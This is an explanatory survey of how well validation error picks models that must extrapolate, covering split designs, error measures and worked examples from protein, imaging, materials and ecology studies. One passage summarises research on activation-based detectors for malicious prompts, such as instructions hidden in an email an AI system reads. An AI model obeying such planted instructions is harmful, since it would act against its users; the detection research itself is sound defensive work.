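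Nagarsekar and colleagues link the change to the cut-off in the training targets. A likely mechanism is that dropout and weight decay discourage extreme predictions. This reduces the error on validation targets from the same limited range as the training targets, but when every deployment target lies above that range, the network underestimates all of them. The paper does not test this mechanism directly.

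Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 48 improved the deployed model on tasks where the ranking by held-out error carried over to the new conditions. It did not help on Hydrophobic Core, because the larger search still selected settings that suited low-fitness variants.

Choosing the network with the fewest parameters gave an error of 22.08, compared with 22.92 when choosing by validation error. The smallest networks had effectively random learning rates, dropout and weight decay, which happened to be closer to the best values than those selected by validation error. The result is not evidence that small networks extrapolate better, since the best candidates were wide.

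### Why curvature did not repair the choice

If validation data can't identify the best model, measurements of the trained network might. A popular idea is that networks generalize better when their weights lie in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely alter the training error. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. Nagarsekar and colleagues tested this eigenvalue and a measure of their own that takes less compute, based on the size of the network's internal activations. They expected such measures to help most where validation was least reliable.

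On Hydrophobic Core, choosing the network with the smallest eigenvalue gave an error of 25.33, worse than the 23.05 from a random choice. Among networks of the same width and depth, those in sharper regions had lower error in deployment, with a correlation of −0.76 between curvature and error. The activation measure did about as well as validation on this dataset.

Combining the activation measure with validation loss improved results on three of the four main tests but raised the error on the fourth, Hydrophobic Core, by 0.73. When networks with mostly inactive units were excluded, only one of the three improvements remained statistically significant. The increase in error on Hydrophobic Core also remained significant.

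One reason is that these measures are meant to track the generalization gap, which is deployment loss minus training loss. Suppose model A has a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, while model B has a training loss of 0.2 and a gap of 0.4. A has the smaller gap, but its deployment loss is 0.7 and B's is 0.6. Choosing the model with the smaller gap would therefore be a mistake, even if the gap were estimated perfectly. The activation measure correlated with the gap on most of the tests but was still not a good selection rule.

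### When almost constant predictions win

On the Amylase task, the activation measure chose networks that gave nearly the same output for every protein, and typically 99.8% of their units were inactive. Their median error was 1.145, the same as that of a rule that always predicts the average training value. They still did better than the networks chosen by validation in all 20 repetitions, typically reducing the squared error by 1.39.

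About a quarter of the Amylase candidates had collapsed in this way. Inactive networks have tiny activations, so they score very well on a measure that rewards small activations. They also did well on squared error because the other networks extrapolated so badly. In 18 of the 20 repetitions, no network with mostly active units had lower error than predicting the training average. But a constant prediction can't rank variants, so it doesn't help someone looking for a better enzyme decide which ones to make.

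The collapsed networks also changed the measured rank transfer. They did badly in validation and well in deployment, so rank transfer was −0.75 with them included. It was 0.01 after Nagarsekar and colleagues removed every network with more than half its units inactive. Rank transfer therefore depends on which models are compared as well as on the shift. It's worth checking whether the models that did better in deployment make useful predictions before calling a reversed ranking a failure of validation.

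### Medical images, deepfakes and malicious prompts

Held-out error can be a good basis for some choices in a project but a poor one for others. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained models to outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions, and tested them on images from other sources. They scored each outline by its overlap with an expert's. In each of six searches over training settings, they chose the setting with the best validation score, then checked which setting did best on each test set. In five of the six searches, a different setting did better on at least one test set.

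These frequent failures are judged by a strict criterion, and the differences in score were small. In one polyp search, other settings beat the chosen one on two test sets by 0.005 and 0.009, but two runs with identical settings could differ by 0.013. One of those two test sets came from the same source as the training data. Averaged over the three polyp sets from outside sources, the chosen setting scored best of the four tried, with 0.757 compared with 0.744 for the next. The searches show that one setting is rarely best on every test set, but they don't show that choosing by validation score measurably worsens results.

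The choice of model type mattered more. For breast ultrasound, Kutlusan and Li compared DINOv2, which was already trained on 142 million ordinary images, with two networks trained from scratch.

| Model | Validation | Institution 1 | Institution 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual U-Net, from scratch | 0.824 | 0.646 | 0.598 |
| Plain U-Net, from scratch | 0.818 | 0.655 | 0.632 |
| DINOv2, adapted | 0.803 | 0.713 | 0.705 |

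The residual U-Net had the best validation score but the worst score at both outside institutions, with a selection regret of 0.067 at one and 0.107 at the other. The exact validation ranking is uncertain because the validation set had only 54 images and each result comes from a single training run. Still, DINOv2 had the highest overlap score on all eight outside test sets in the study, including those for polyps and skin, and this advantage barely appeared in held-out data from the training source.

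A larger validation set might not prevent such a reversal. In *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026), Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues trained a model to detect fake face images and compared two versions from the same training run. One was the snapshot with the best validation accuracy, and the other averaged the network's weights over the later part of training.

| Version | Validation (39,428 images) | Test (10,905 images) |
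|---|---|---|
| Best snapshot | 98.43% | 88.85% |
| Averaged weights | 97.67% | 94.76% |

The snapshot's 0.76-point lead in validation was too large to be sampling noise. But its accuracy fell by 9.58 points on the test images, while the averaged version's fell by 2.91, so the snapshot ended up 5.91 points behind. It made 1,216 errors, about twice as many as the averaged version, and in 1,143 of them it labelled a genuine photograph as fake.

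Nakib and colleagues suggest that the snapshot had learned to treat blur, noise and compression as signs of forgery. In a small sample of test images, its only two errors were on genuine but badly degraded images. The validation and test images came from the same collection, so the analyst could not have predicted the problem from their origin. Still, this is one training run with two versions to choose between, so it shows that a serious reversal can happen but not how often.

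A large fall in performance is weaker evidence that the ranking of models has changed. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts, such as instructions hidden in an email that an AI system reads. The data came from 18 collections. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. When Fomin left out each collection in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912.

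Many of the collections contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could do well by recognizing which collection a prompt came from. Another classifier identified the collection with 96.6% accuracy. However, removing the 14 features that Fomin identified as shortcuts hardly changed the result, and the paper doesn't claim that those features caused the gap.

The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 is for a single classifier, so it can't show whether the ranking of models changes. Fomin's results allow a small comparison of four language models.

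| Language model | Cross-validation AUC | AUC with whole collections left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

Gemma was best on both measures, so choosing by cross-validation would have had no regret. But Llama ranked last in cross-validation and second under the new conditions. All four cross-validation scores were within 0.003 of one another, so they gave almost no basis for choosing among the other three models. If Gemma had been too large to run, an analyst using cross-validation would have chosen a Qwen model and lost at least 0.067 in AUC.

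### Which shifts preserve the order

The ranking is most likely to hold when the new conditions make the task harder in the same way for every candidate. Many of the image collections that Miller and colleagues studied seem to fit this description, as do the unfamiliar molecular scaffolds. The ranking is also more likely to hold when the candidates differ widely in quality, because a model with a large lead can stay ahead even if its error rises somewhat more than the others'.

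Held-out error is more likely to pick the wrong model under two kinds of shift. In the first, a clue that some candidates rely on disappears or reverses, as with colour in Colored MNIST and possibly image quality in the deepfake test. In the second, the targets move beyond the training range, and the settings that worked best within it no longer suit the task. Hydrophobic Core is the clearest case of this, though it is only one dataset. Candidates with different pretraining need a separate check, because held-out data may not show what the pretraining contributes under new conditions.

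These categories don't always predict whether model rankings will carry over to new conditions. Unfamiliar scaffolds and unfamiliar drugs both involve new chemistry, but rank transfer was at least 0.44 on the molecular tests and only 0.19 for drug response. Distance from the training data doesn't reliably predict rank transfer either, or even how hard the new data will be. Among Kutlusan and Li's outside polyp sets, the one furthest from the training images by their measure was the easiest.

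## How is data split so that it tests extrapolation?

Analysts usually have no labelled data from the new conditions they expect. The closest substitute is an extrapolation split, which divides the existing data so that the test examples lie beyond the training examples in the way that deployment examples will. There are many ways to make such a split, and the choice can change which candidate model the analyst selects.

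### One small dataset, split three ways

Suppose a laboratory has measured the strength of three alloys at four temperatures. The numbers are invented and in megapascals.

| Alloy | 100 °C | 200 °C | 300 °C | 400 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1% nickel) | 200 | 178 | 158 | 140 |
| B (2% nickel) | 230 | 208 | 188 | 170 |
| C (3% nickel) | 245 | 223 | 203 | 185 |

There are three candidate models. The neighbour model averages the same alloy's strengths at the nearest temperatures on either side, or copies the nearest one if only one side has data. The separate-lines model fits a straight line to each alloy. Neither of these uses the nickel content, so for an unknown alloy they average their predictions for the known ones. The joint model fits a single formula, strength = a + b × nickel + c × temperature, to all the data.

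A random split might hold out A at 200 °C, B at 300 °C and C at 200 °C. A cut on one input holds out everything at 400 °C. A cluster split treats each alloy as a cluster and holds out one of them, here alloy C. These are the root mean square errors on the held-out measurements:

| Split | Neighbour | Separate lines | Joint formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 400 °C held out | 18.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
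| Alloy C held out | 30.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |

A different model does best on each split. The neighbour model does best on the random split because every held-out point has measurements on both sides. It can't follow the trend past 300 °C, so choosing it for use at 400 °C would give a selection regret of 14.7. The joint formula fits the known alloys worst, but it is the only candidate that can use a new alloy's nickel content. The temperature cut is the right test for a part that will run hotter, and the cluster split for an alloy with more nickel.

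If the laboratory holds out alloy B instead, all three models have an error of about 7.5. B lies between A and C, so averaging the other two alloys works as well as the formula, and the test no longer separates the models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) found a similar difference between inner and outer groups in real measurements. It fits lines to results at five evenly spaced settings, leaving out each setting in turn. The median error was 8% to 9% of the data's span for the three inner settings and about 17% for the two at the ends. An average over all five would mostly measure interpolation, because three of them are inner settings.

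### Cuts along the inputs

To make a one-input cut, the analyst picks a threshold in one variable, trains on the data on one side and tests on the other. This tests whether a model keeps working as that variable grows or shrinks. *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters* (2025) splits clusters of sulfuric acid and water molecules by size, training models on the energies of small clusters and testing them on the largest clusters in the data. With 13,000 training examples, kernel ridge regression had a mean absolute error of 0.63 kcal/mol, compared with 1.63 for the best nearest-neighbour model. Kernel ridge regression also did better in ordinary cross-validation, but by a smaller margin.

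Splitting the data on one input can mislead when other variables change along with that input. If a laboratory made all its hottest measurements on a new instrument, a split on temperature also tests how well the model predicts across the change of instrument.

It also matters which side of the training range is held out. Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, trained two kinds of neural network on the middle period of heat spreading through a rod. They had an exact solution to check predictions against at every earlier and later time. Both networks were accurate within the training period, but their errors rose substantially when they predicted backward toward the start, which a test on later times alone would have missed. Heat flow smooths out temperature differences, so small errors shrink when a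 model predicts forward and grow when it predicts backward.

When several inputs may go out of range together in deployment, the analyst can train on an inner box, made up of the examples whose inputs all lie in the middle part of their ranges, and test on the shell around it. This works well with two or three inputs, but with more inputs the box leaves out too much of the data. Suppose the inputs are independent and evenly spread, and the box covers the middle 80% of each range. It then contains 64% of the examples with two inputs but only 11% with ten. To keep 80% of the examples with ten inputs, the box would have to cover about 98% of each range. About 90% of the examples in the shell would then be outside the box in only one input, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that the model does well when several inputs are extreme together.

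Garcia and Naets (2025), in *Beyond Limits*, tested whether holding out the edge of the data leads to better model choices. Their method, leave-boundary-out, is meant for engineers who fit a fast approximate model to known designs and then use it to look for better ones outside the known range. A model's settings affect its error more outside the training data than inside, so holding out the edge reveals differences that a random split barely shows. On synthetic problems and four real cases from mechanical, process and materials engineering, models chosen this way consistently extrapolated better than those chosen with a typical split, though they interpolated somewhat worse. They were also usually simpler.

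The method also narrowed the gap between radial kernel models and models that follow a trend, so part of the kernel models' disadvantage came from settings chosen for interpolation. Error at the edge of the known data is still only a proxy for error beyond it, and testing on a thin shell can lead to choosing the wrong candidate, as happened in the sine example with test points up to about 1.18.

### Sorting by the target

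People who search for a stronger material or a better drug want models that can predict values higher than any in their data. To test this, they sort the examples by target value, train on the lower part and test on the top. *Learning to extrapolate using continued fractions* (2020), which is mainly about predicting the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, trains on examples from the lower 90% of targets and tests on examples from the top 10%. It counts how many predictions exceed the training maximum. Wang and King (2024), in *Extrapolation Is Not the Same as Interpolation*, similarly scored models on whether they could identify examples with higher values than any in training.

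The most detailed recent test of this kind is *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of exact calculations that turns 114 mathematics problems into tables. For each problem, a language model wrote one program that generates new input numbers and another that calculates the answer. The tested models receive only the inputs and answers. In the main comparison, on 100 grade-school problems, each model trains on 102 rows and predicts another 26. The extrapolation split holds out the rows with the largest answers.

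In this split, 96.2% of the test answers were larger than every training answer, yet 82.3% of the test rows had every input within its training range. For example, suppose the training data contains two orders, 10 items at $2 each and 2 items at $10 each, which both cost $20. A test order of 10 items at $10 each costs $100, although neither the quantity nor the price is new. The split therefore mainly tests whether a model can predict larger answers, and is a weaker test of how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

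Cheng and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched the true answer after rounding to the nearest whole number. The table gives the percentage correct for some of their methods. PySR is a program that searches for an explicit formula, and TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on many synthetic tables.

| Method | Random split | Largest answers held out |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 81.9 | 76.1 |
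| Quadratic polynomial | 42.0 | 38.0 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5 | 7.8 |
| Log-linear regression | 25.2 | 21.8 |
| Linear regression | 17.2 | 14.7 |
| Random forest | 4.6 | 0.0 |

PySR did best on both splits, so an analyst with all six candidates would have lost no accuracy by using the random split to choose. Without PySR and the quadratic polynomial, the analyst would have chosen TabPFN, even though log-linear regression's accuracy on the extrapolation questions was 14 percentage points higher. This reversal depends on scoring exact answers, because TabPFN followed the general trend of the larger answers better than log-linear regression did but rarely got them exactly right.

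More data of the same kind barely improved extrapolation. When Cheng and colleagues increased each table from 128 to 2,048 rows, TabPFN's accuracy rose from 39.5% to 62.0% on the random split but only from 7.8% to 8.2% on the extrapolation split. For most of the problems, 102 rows were enough for PySR to recover the rule.

Splitting by target value will almost certainly rule out decision trees, because most of them can't predict above the highest target in the training data. This is useful if targets will be higher in deployment. If only the inputs will be unfamiliar, and the targets will stay within the training range, the split rules out trees for a limitation that won't matter.

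Noise causes another problem, because the highest measurements tend to be ones that noise has raised. If the true values and the noise are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the noise in the top fifth of measurements averages 0.99 standard deviations above zero. A perfect model would underpredict those measurements by that amount on average, so the split would favour a candidate that predicts too high. TabularMath avoids this because its answers contain no noise.

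The same kind of split can test methods for evaluating AI systems. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares ways to estimate a language model's benchmark score from a tenth of the questions, using other models' results as training data. When the training data came only from the weakest 50% or 70% of models and the test used the top 30%, averaging scores on a random sample of questions beat all but one of the more elaborate methods. The elaborate methods relied on patterns among the weaker models that the stronger ones did not share.

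### Clusters and scaffolds

In materials science and chemistry, a single variable may not capture what makes a new case unfamiliar. To test whether a model works on a new family of examples, analysts can use leave-one-cluster-out validation, in which a clustering algorithm groups examples with similar inputs and the model is tested on a group left out of training. A scaffold split groups molecules by core structure and also tests the model on groups it has not seen.

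Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2023) used cluster splits to compare simple and complex models on nine datasets, including melting points, concrete strength and the weight of fish. The simple model was a straight line fitted to one feature, which was made by multiplying powers or logarithms of two to five inputs. The complex models, a random forest and a neural network, used all the original inputs. The researchers split each dataset ten times at random and ten times by cluster. For the cluster splits, the algorithm formed 3 to 10 clusters and assigned each one at random to training, validation or testing.

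The error in the table is the root mean square error divided by the standard deviation of the test targets, so a value of 1 means the typical error is as large as the spread of the targets.

| | Random splits | Cluster splits |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, one-feature line | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Median error, complex models | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Splits in which the complex models won | 87% | 60% |

The complex models' large advantage almost disappeared. For fish weights and the heat capacity of molecules, the one-feature line nearly always predicted better on the cluster splits. Overall, though, the complex models still did slightly better, so these results don't support choosing the simpler model by default.

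Two details complicate the comparison. A single cluster often has a narrower spread of targets than the whole dataset, which raises this error measure even if the predictions are no worse. This affects comparisons between the two columns but not between models on the same split. The simple model also had an advantage, because Muckley and colleagues chose its feature from 500,000 random combinations by how well each one tracked the targets in the validation set, which in the cluster splits came from clusters outside the training data. The complex models used default settings and were not tuned on the validation set.

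Cluster splits also depend on the number of clusters and on how the analyst scales the inputs. A held-out cluster may lie between two training clusters, as alloy B did. Different scaffolds can still be similar, as with benzene and pyridine, which differ at only one position in the ring.

### Splits that turn out to be interpolation

Groups that specialists consider new may not be new to a model. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* examines more than 700 tasks in which models predict properties of materials from a held-out group, such as all materials containing a certain element. On one large database, the neural network ALIGNN explained more than 95% of the variation in energy for 85% of the left-out elements. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, did so for 68%.

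The study then reduced the models' representations of the materials to two dimensions and estimated how densely the training data covered the region around each test material. In one test, the models trained on materials with up to four elements and predicted those with five or more. In this test, 92% of the test materials were in well-covered regions, although earlier work had presented success on it as a new ability of large models. By contrast, when the researchers left oxygen out of the training data, 87% of the oxygen compounds in another database were outside the well-covered regions, and predictions for them were very poor.

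Easy and hard splits ranked the candidate models differently, so the choice of split can affect which model is chosen. When the held-out groups were crystal structures, the models ranked much as they did on in-range data. When the held-out element was hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, the hardest elements to leave out, the random forest was best or second best, even though it had the highest in-range error of the five models. An average over hundreds of mostly easy tasks would hide the random forest's strong results on these hard ones.

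Whether a split tests extrapolation also depends on how a model represents the left-out group, so the same split may be interpolation for one model and extrapolation for another. ALIGNN and the tree models describe an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, so a missing element can fall between familiar ones. The language model LLM-Prop receives each element as a separate symbol, which may not show how similar the element is to others. LLM-Prop had good in-range accuracy but was the worst model on most of the left-out elements.

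The density check is limited because reducing the data to two dimensions distorts distances, the threshold for "well covered" is a choice, and density only partly predicted the error. An easy split is still a fair test if the model will be used on the same kind of material, but it can't support a claim that the model extrapolates.

### Time, sequence length and new combinations

In a time split, the analyst trains on data up to a certain date and tests on what came later. This imitates how people use forecasting models, but the later data may not be very different from the earlier data. *Controlling extrapolations of nuclear properties with feature selection* (2022) includes a time split that tests on 70 nuclei that are in a 2020 database but not in its 2003 version. These nuclei are still fairly close to the training data, so the study also uses a split that tests predictions much further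 from it.

Testing a model at new locations does not reliably show how it will perform under future conditions. *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate* (Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues, 2025) found that neural networks could do well in cross-validation and at new locations but still extrapolate badly to a changed climate. They had not learned that the quantity they were predicting levels off. The network that extrapolated best had a maximum output built into its design, so its predictions had to level off.

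With text or arithmetic, analysts can train a model on short sequences and test it on longer ones. For example, they can train it on sums of five-digit numbers and test it on sums of ten-digit numbers. This tests whether the model has learned a procedure that also works on longer inputs. But a model may fail for a narrower reason, such as how it encodes the positions of digits. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which this encoding strongly affected results on arithmetic.

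A combination split holds out certain pairings of familiar parts, such as heat with high rainfall in the wheat example. The analyst needs to check that every part appears in the training data. Otherwise a model may fail because a part is unfamiliar, not because it can't combine the parts.

### The dispute over splitting maps

Ecologists often measure something at a few hundred sites and use a model to map it over a whole region. Nearby places tend to be alike, so a random split puts many test sites next to very similar training sites. To avoid this, some researchers divide the map into blocks and hold out whole blocks. In one example from central Africa, a model appeared to explain between 14% and 53% of the variation in forest biomass, depending on the evaluation method.

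In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argued that blocking makes maps seem less accurate than they are. They treated an existing biomass map of a 1,642 by 928 kilometre part of the Amazon as the truth. They drew 500 sites, trained a random forest, estimated its error with several kinds of cross-validation and compared the estimates with its actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

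Ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the sites were spread evenly or at random, but too optimistic when they were clustered. The two spatial methods were too pessimistic in all three cases. The worse one removed every training site within 350 kilometres of the test site, even though most places on the map had a training site much nearer. Wadoux and colleagues recommend collecting a new random sample from the mapped area, which gives an unbiased estimate regardless of how similar nearby places are.

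Such a sample is often too expensive, so defenders of spatial splits have looked for ways to match the split to the map. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, start by measuring the distance from each place on the map to its nearest training site. If the training sites are not clustered relative to the map, the algorithm uses ordinary random folds. If they are, it groups the sites in up to 100 different ways and merges the groups into folds. For each version it then measures the distances from held-out sites to the nearest remaining site. It keeps the folds that make the following quantity smallest:

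W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_map(r)| dr

G_test(r) is the share of held-out sites with a training site within distance r, and G_map(r) is the same share for places on the map. In simulations with five sampling patterns, the method gave reasonably reliable error estimates for all five, while random folds failed on clustered data. The method's estimates were better when W was smaller.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, reran the Amazon simulation with two more sampling patterns, one that left some areas without sites and one where the map covered an entirely new region. They agree with Wadoux's group that block splits overestimate the error when sites are evenly spread. The distance-matched folds were reliable for every pattern except the new region, where every cross-validation method, including the spatial ones,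 underestimated the error. Matching distances could not reproduce conditions missing from the data.

So both sides' results support choosing the split according to where the model will make predictions. Their dispute is about the size of the error, however, and the simulations used only random forests, so they don't show which split is best for choosing among several models.

### Designing a split

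The analyst can compare each input's training range with the range expected in deployment, then split the data along the input expected to go furthest out of range. For example, researchers who predict the performance of large AI models from small ones hold out the largest models or training runs. If several inputs might go out of range, each needs its own split, because a single average could hide a failure on one of them. The Python package astartes provides many ready-made splits, which *Extrapolation and Interpolation in Machine Learning Modeling with Fast Food and astartes* compares visually, but the analyst still has to judge which one resembles deployment.

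The analyst must also decide how far the test data should be from the training data. A reasonable starting point is to make this distance the same fraction of the training range as it will be in deployment. If the data cover a range of width w and deployment will go r × w beyond it, the analyst trains on a section of width w/(1 + r), starting at the end farthest from deployment, and tests at the other end of the range. Suppose the alloy data ran continuously from 100 to 400 °C and the part had to work at 500 °C. Then r is 1/3, and the analyst would train on data up to 325 °C and test at 400 °C. For variables that span several powers of ten, a logarithmic scale usually makes more sense for this calculation.

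Testing at several distances from the training range helps because the candidate with the lower error can change as the distance grows. If one candidate is better at every distance, there is more reason to expect it to stay better in deployment. If the order changes, the results at the distance closest to that of the deployment inputs should count most. Each distance needs enough test examples to distinguish the difference between candidates from noise.

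The last decision is how much training data to hold out. If the examples are evenly spread and deployment will double the range, the formula above leaves only half of them for training. The analyst also has to divide the examples beyond the cut into validation and test sets. After choosing a model, it makes sense to refit it on all the data, including the held-out edge. To see how much of the error comes from having fewer training examples, the analyst can train each candidate on a random subset of the same size and test it on in-range data. A model that does well on that test but badly beyond the cut has a problem with extrapolation, and more data from the same range may not fix it.

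## Which error measure should be used outside the range?

An extrapolation split gives the analyst many errors for each candidate model. To compare candidates, the analyst has to reduce each model's errors to a single number, and which model is selected can depend on how this is done.

Let yᵢ be the true value at test point i, ŷᵢ the prediction and eᵢ = |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| the absolute error. Suppose an analyst tests two models on 1,000 points. Model A has an error of 0.1 on every point. Model B has an error of 0.01 on 999 points and 50 on the last one.

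| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Σeᵢ/n | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Root mean square error | √(Σeᵢ²/n) | 0.1 | 1.58 |
| 99th percentile error | the error that 99% of points do not exceed | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Maximum absolute error | the largest eᵢ | 0.1 | 50 |

B is better by mean absolute error and by tail percentile error (here, the 99th percentile). A is better by the other two measures. If the harm from an error is proportional to its size, B's errors do less harm in total. If an error of 50 would wreck a machine, only A is acceptable.

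Two other measures are useful when the true values span several powers of ten. Relative error divides eᵢ by |yᵢ|, and researchers often use it, as a percentage, to test formulas that predict results for large AI models from results for small ones. Log error is |log₁₀ŷᵢ − log₁₀yᵢ|, so a log error of 1 means the prediction is wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose the true values are 1,000 and 0.001. One model predicts 990 and 0.1, and another predicts 900 and 0.001. The first has the lower mean absolute error, 5 compared with 50, although its second prediction is 100 times the true value. The second has the lower mean log error, 0.02 compared with 1.00.

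In *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*, Janssen, Branca and Buck (2026) explain why they use log error to evaluate surrogates, which are fast models that replace slow calculations, in this case of the chemistry of gas in space. The amounts of different substances in the gas span up to 30 powers of ten, so absolute error barely reflects mistakes in the scarce ones. Relative error favours models that predict too little, because a prediction 1,000 times too high has a relative error of 99,900%, while one 1,000 times too low has a relative error of only 99.9%. The log error is 3 in both cases.

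### When the largest error should decide

The maximum error is the natural measure when predictions must stay within a hard tolerance. Engineers often report the share of test points within the tolerance instead, which is more stable. In *Active Learning Enhanced Surrogate Modeling of Jet Engines in JuliaSim*, Abdelrehim, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) describe a surrogate, built with their own company's software, for a jet-engine simulation. Its thrust predictions were within 0.1% of the simulation for 98.44% of 100,000 test points. Most of the largest errors were at the edge of the range of flight conditions, a pattern that an average would have hidden. Leaving out the top fifth of the speed range cut the number of points outside the tolerance by about a factor of ten.

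A model that passes every test may still sometimes break the tolerance. If its true failure rate is p, it passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is below 5% when p is more than about 3/n, so passing 1,000 out of 1,000 tests is good evidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

Large errors also matter when a simulation uses each prediction to calculate the next input. Yin and Li (2025), in *Learning Task-Specific Predictive Models for Scientific Computing*, prove that the error in the final result is at most a constant times the model's largest error at the points the simulation visits. Suppose the model predicts how fast a quantity changes, and the simulation moves forward in steps of length τ. If M is that largest error and L limits how steeply the true rate varies with the quantity, the error after n steps is at most

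M × ((1 + τL)ⁿ − 1)/L.

With L = 1 and τ = 0.01, this is 1.7M after 100 steps and 144M after 500.

The maximum error over a whole test set can still pick the wrong model for a simulation. In one of Yin and Li's examples, a quantity x starts at 1 and changes at the rate −|x|, so it shrinks toward zero and never becomes negative. The candidate models for this rate are straight lines, and the training data cover −1 to 1. The line with the lowest squared error is the constant −1/2, which takes x below zero after two units of time. The line −x gives the correct path because it matches the true rate for every positive x. Yet over the whole interval its root mean square error is 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the constant, and its maximum error is 2, compared with 0.5, so only the errors at points on the path show which model is better.

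An optimizer that uses a model to search for the best design tends to choose designs that the model overrates. If the model's maximum error is M, the chosen design is at most 2M worse than the best one, because the model can overrate the chosen design by at most M and underrate the best one by at most M. A low average error gives no such guarantee. Suppose a model is accurate on 99.9% of designs but rates the other 0.1% above all of them. A search through 1,000 random designs will include an overrated design, and therefore choose one, with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

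Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, tested 432 surrogates on three design tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate. A model's rate of large errors on random designs was a poor predictor of large errors on the designs it picked. Two linear models made with the same recipe overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of designs by more than the tolerance. When they chose from 1,000 designs at a time, one never picked a design it had overrated by that much, and the other always did.

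Ma and Zhao recommend testing the model's choices directly. In each round, the analyst measures the design the model ranks highest in a random pool and one fresh random design. With 120 rounds, the share in which the fresh design was clearly better had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the value lost in later searches. For R², a common measure of fit, the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.80.

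### Why the maximum is unreliable

The maximum error depends on a single test point, so one bad label can decide which model is chosen. Suppose a true value of 5 is mistyped as 50. A model that correctly predicts 5 has an error of 45 there, while a model that predicts 6 has an error of 44. If these are their largest errors, choosing by maximum error selects the less accurate model.

Ordinary noise in the labels tends to make the maximum error grow with the size of the test set. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a perfect model typically has a maximum error of about 0.27 on 100 test points and 0.40 on 10,000. Comparing maxima from test sets of different sizes is therefore unfair to the model tested on more points.

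Future errors can exceed the largest test error. Suppose N test errors and one future error are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each of the N + 1 errors is then equally likely to be the largest. Junike and Oesting point out in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) that the future error therefore exceeds the largest test error with probability 1/(N + 1). After 999 test points, each new prediction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error, so a million predictions would produce 1,000 larger errors on average.

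This result holds for any shape of distribution, but only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the future ones. It also does not show how much larger the future errors will be.

### Estimating the rare errors

Junike and Oesting estimate the size of rare errors from the pattern of the largest ones in the test set. Under mild conditions, the errors above a high threshold approximately follow a known family of curves, the generalized Pareto distributions. The analyst sorts the N test errors, takes the k largest and sets the threshold u at the next one down. The chance that a new error E exceeds some larger value x is then approximately

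P(E > x) ≈ (k/N) × (1 − (x − u)/(x* − u))^(−1/γ).

Here x* is the largest possible error, which is finite for a continuous function on a closed, bounded region. The negative number γ controls how fast the probability falls to zero as x approaches x*. The analyst estimates x* from the spacing of the largest errors, then estimates γ from the positions of the top k errors between u and x*.

They tried this on a neural network that prices American put options, contracts that give the holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price up to a certain date. Banks want such networks because the exact calculation is slow. Each test set had 100,000 contracts, and about 270 errors exceeded the threshold of a third of a cent. The estimated chance of an error above the threshold was 0.26%, compared with 0.25% over 100 test sets combined. Such errors exceeded the threshold by 0.03 cents on average, and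 the estimate of this excess was almost exactly right.

At the threshold, the formula reduces to k/N, so the close match there shows little more than that the count was correct. The estimates further out are a better test. They stayed accurate up to the error that only 0.01% of contracts exceed, and became unreliable beyond it because x* is hard to estimate. About ten errors in a test set of this size are larger than that one, so the method did not reliably predict errors much rarer than those in the data. The test contracts were also all inside the training range. To use the method outside that range, the test errors would have to come from out-of-range inputs like those in deployment.

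### Limiting the true maximum with a grid

With one input, it is sometimes possible to prove a limit on the maximum. This requires a Lipschitz bound on the error, which is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the error by at most L × d. Suppose the analyst tests the model on a grid with spacing h that includes both ends of the interval. Every input is then within h/2 of a grid point, so

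true maximum ≤ largest error on the grid + L × h/2.

The earlier sine example compared x − x³/6 and 0.98 sin x with the true function, sin x. On a grid from 1 to 3 with a spacing of 0.1, their largest errors are 1.64 and 0.020. The errors change at a rate of at most 2.51 and 0.02, so the true maxima are at most 1.77 and 0.021. The 21 grid points are therefore enough to prove that 0.98 sin x has the smaller maximum error on the whole interval.

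The method works best when the analyst can calculate the true function wherever needed. *ReachNN* (2019) uses it to bound the difference between a neural network controller and a simpler polynomial that approximates it. With measured data, L is usually unknown because it depends on how steep the true function is, so choosing a value for L means making an assumption about how that function behaves.

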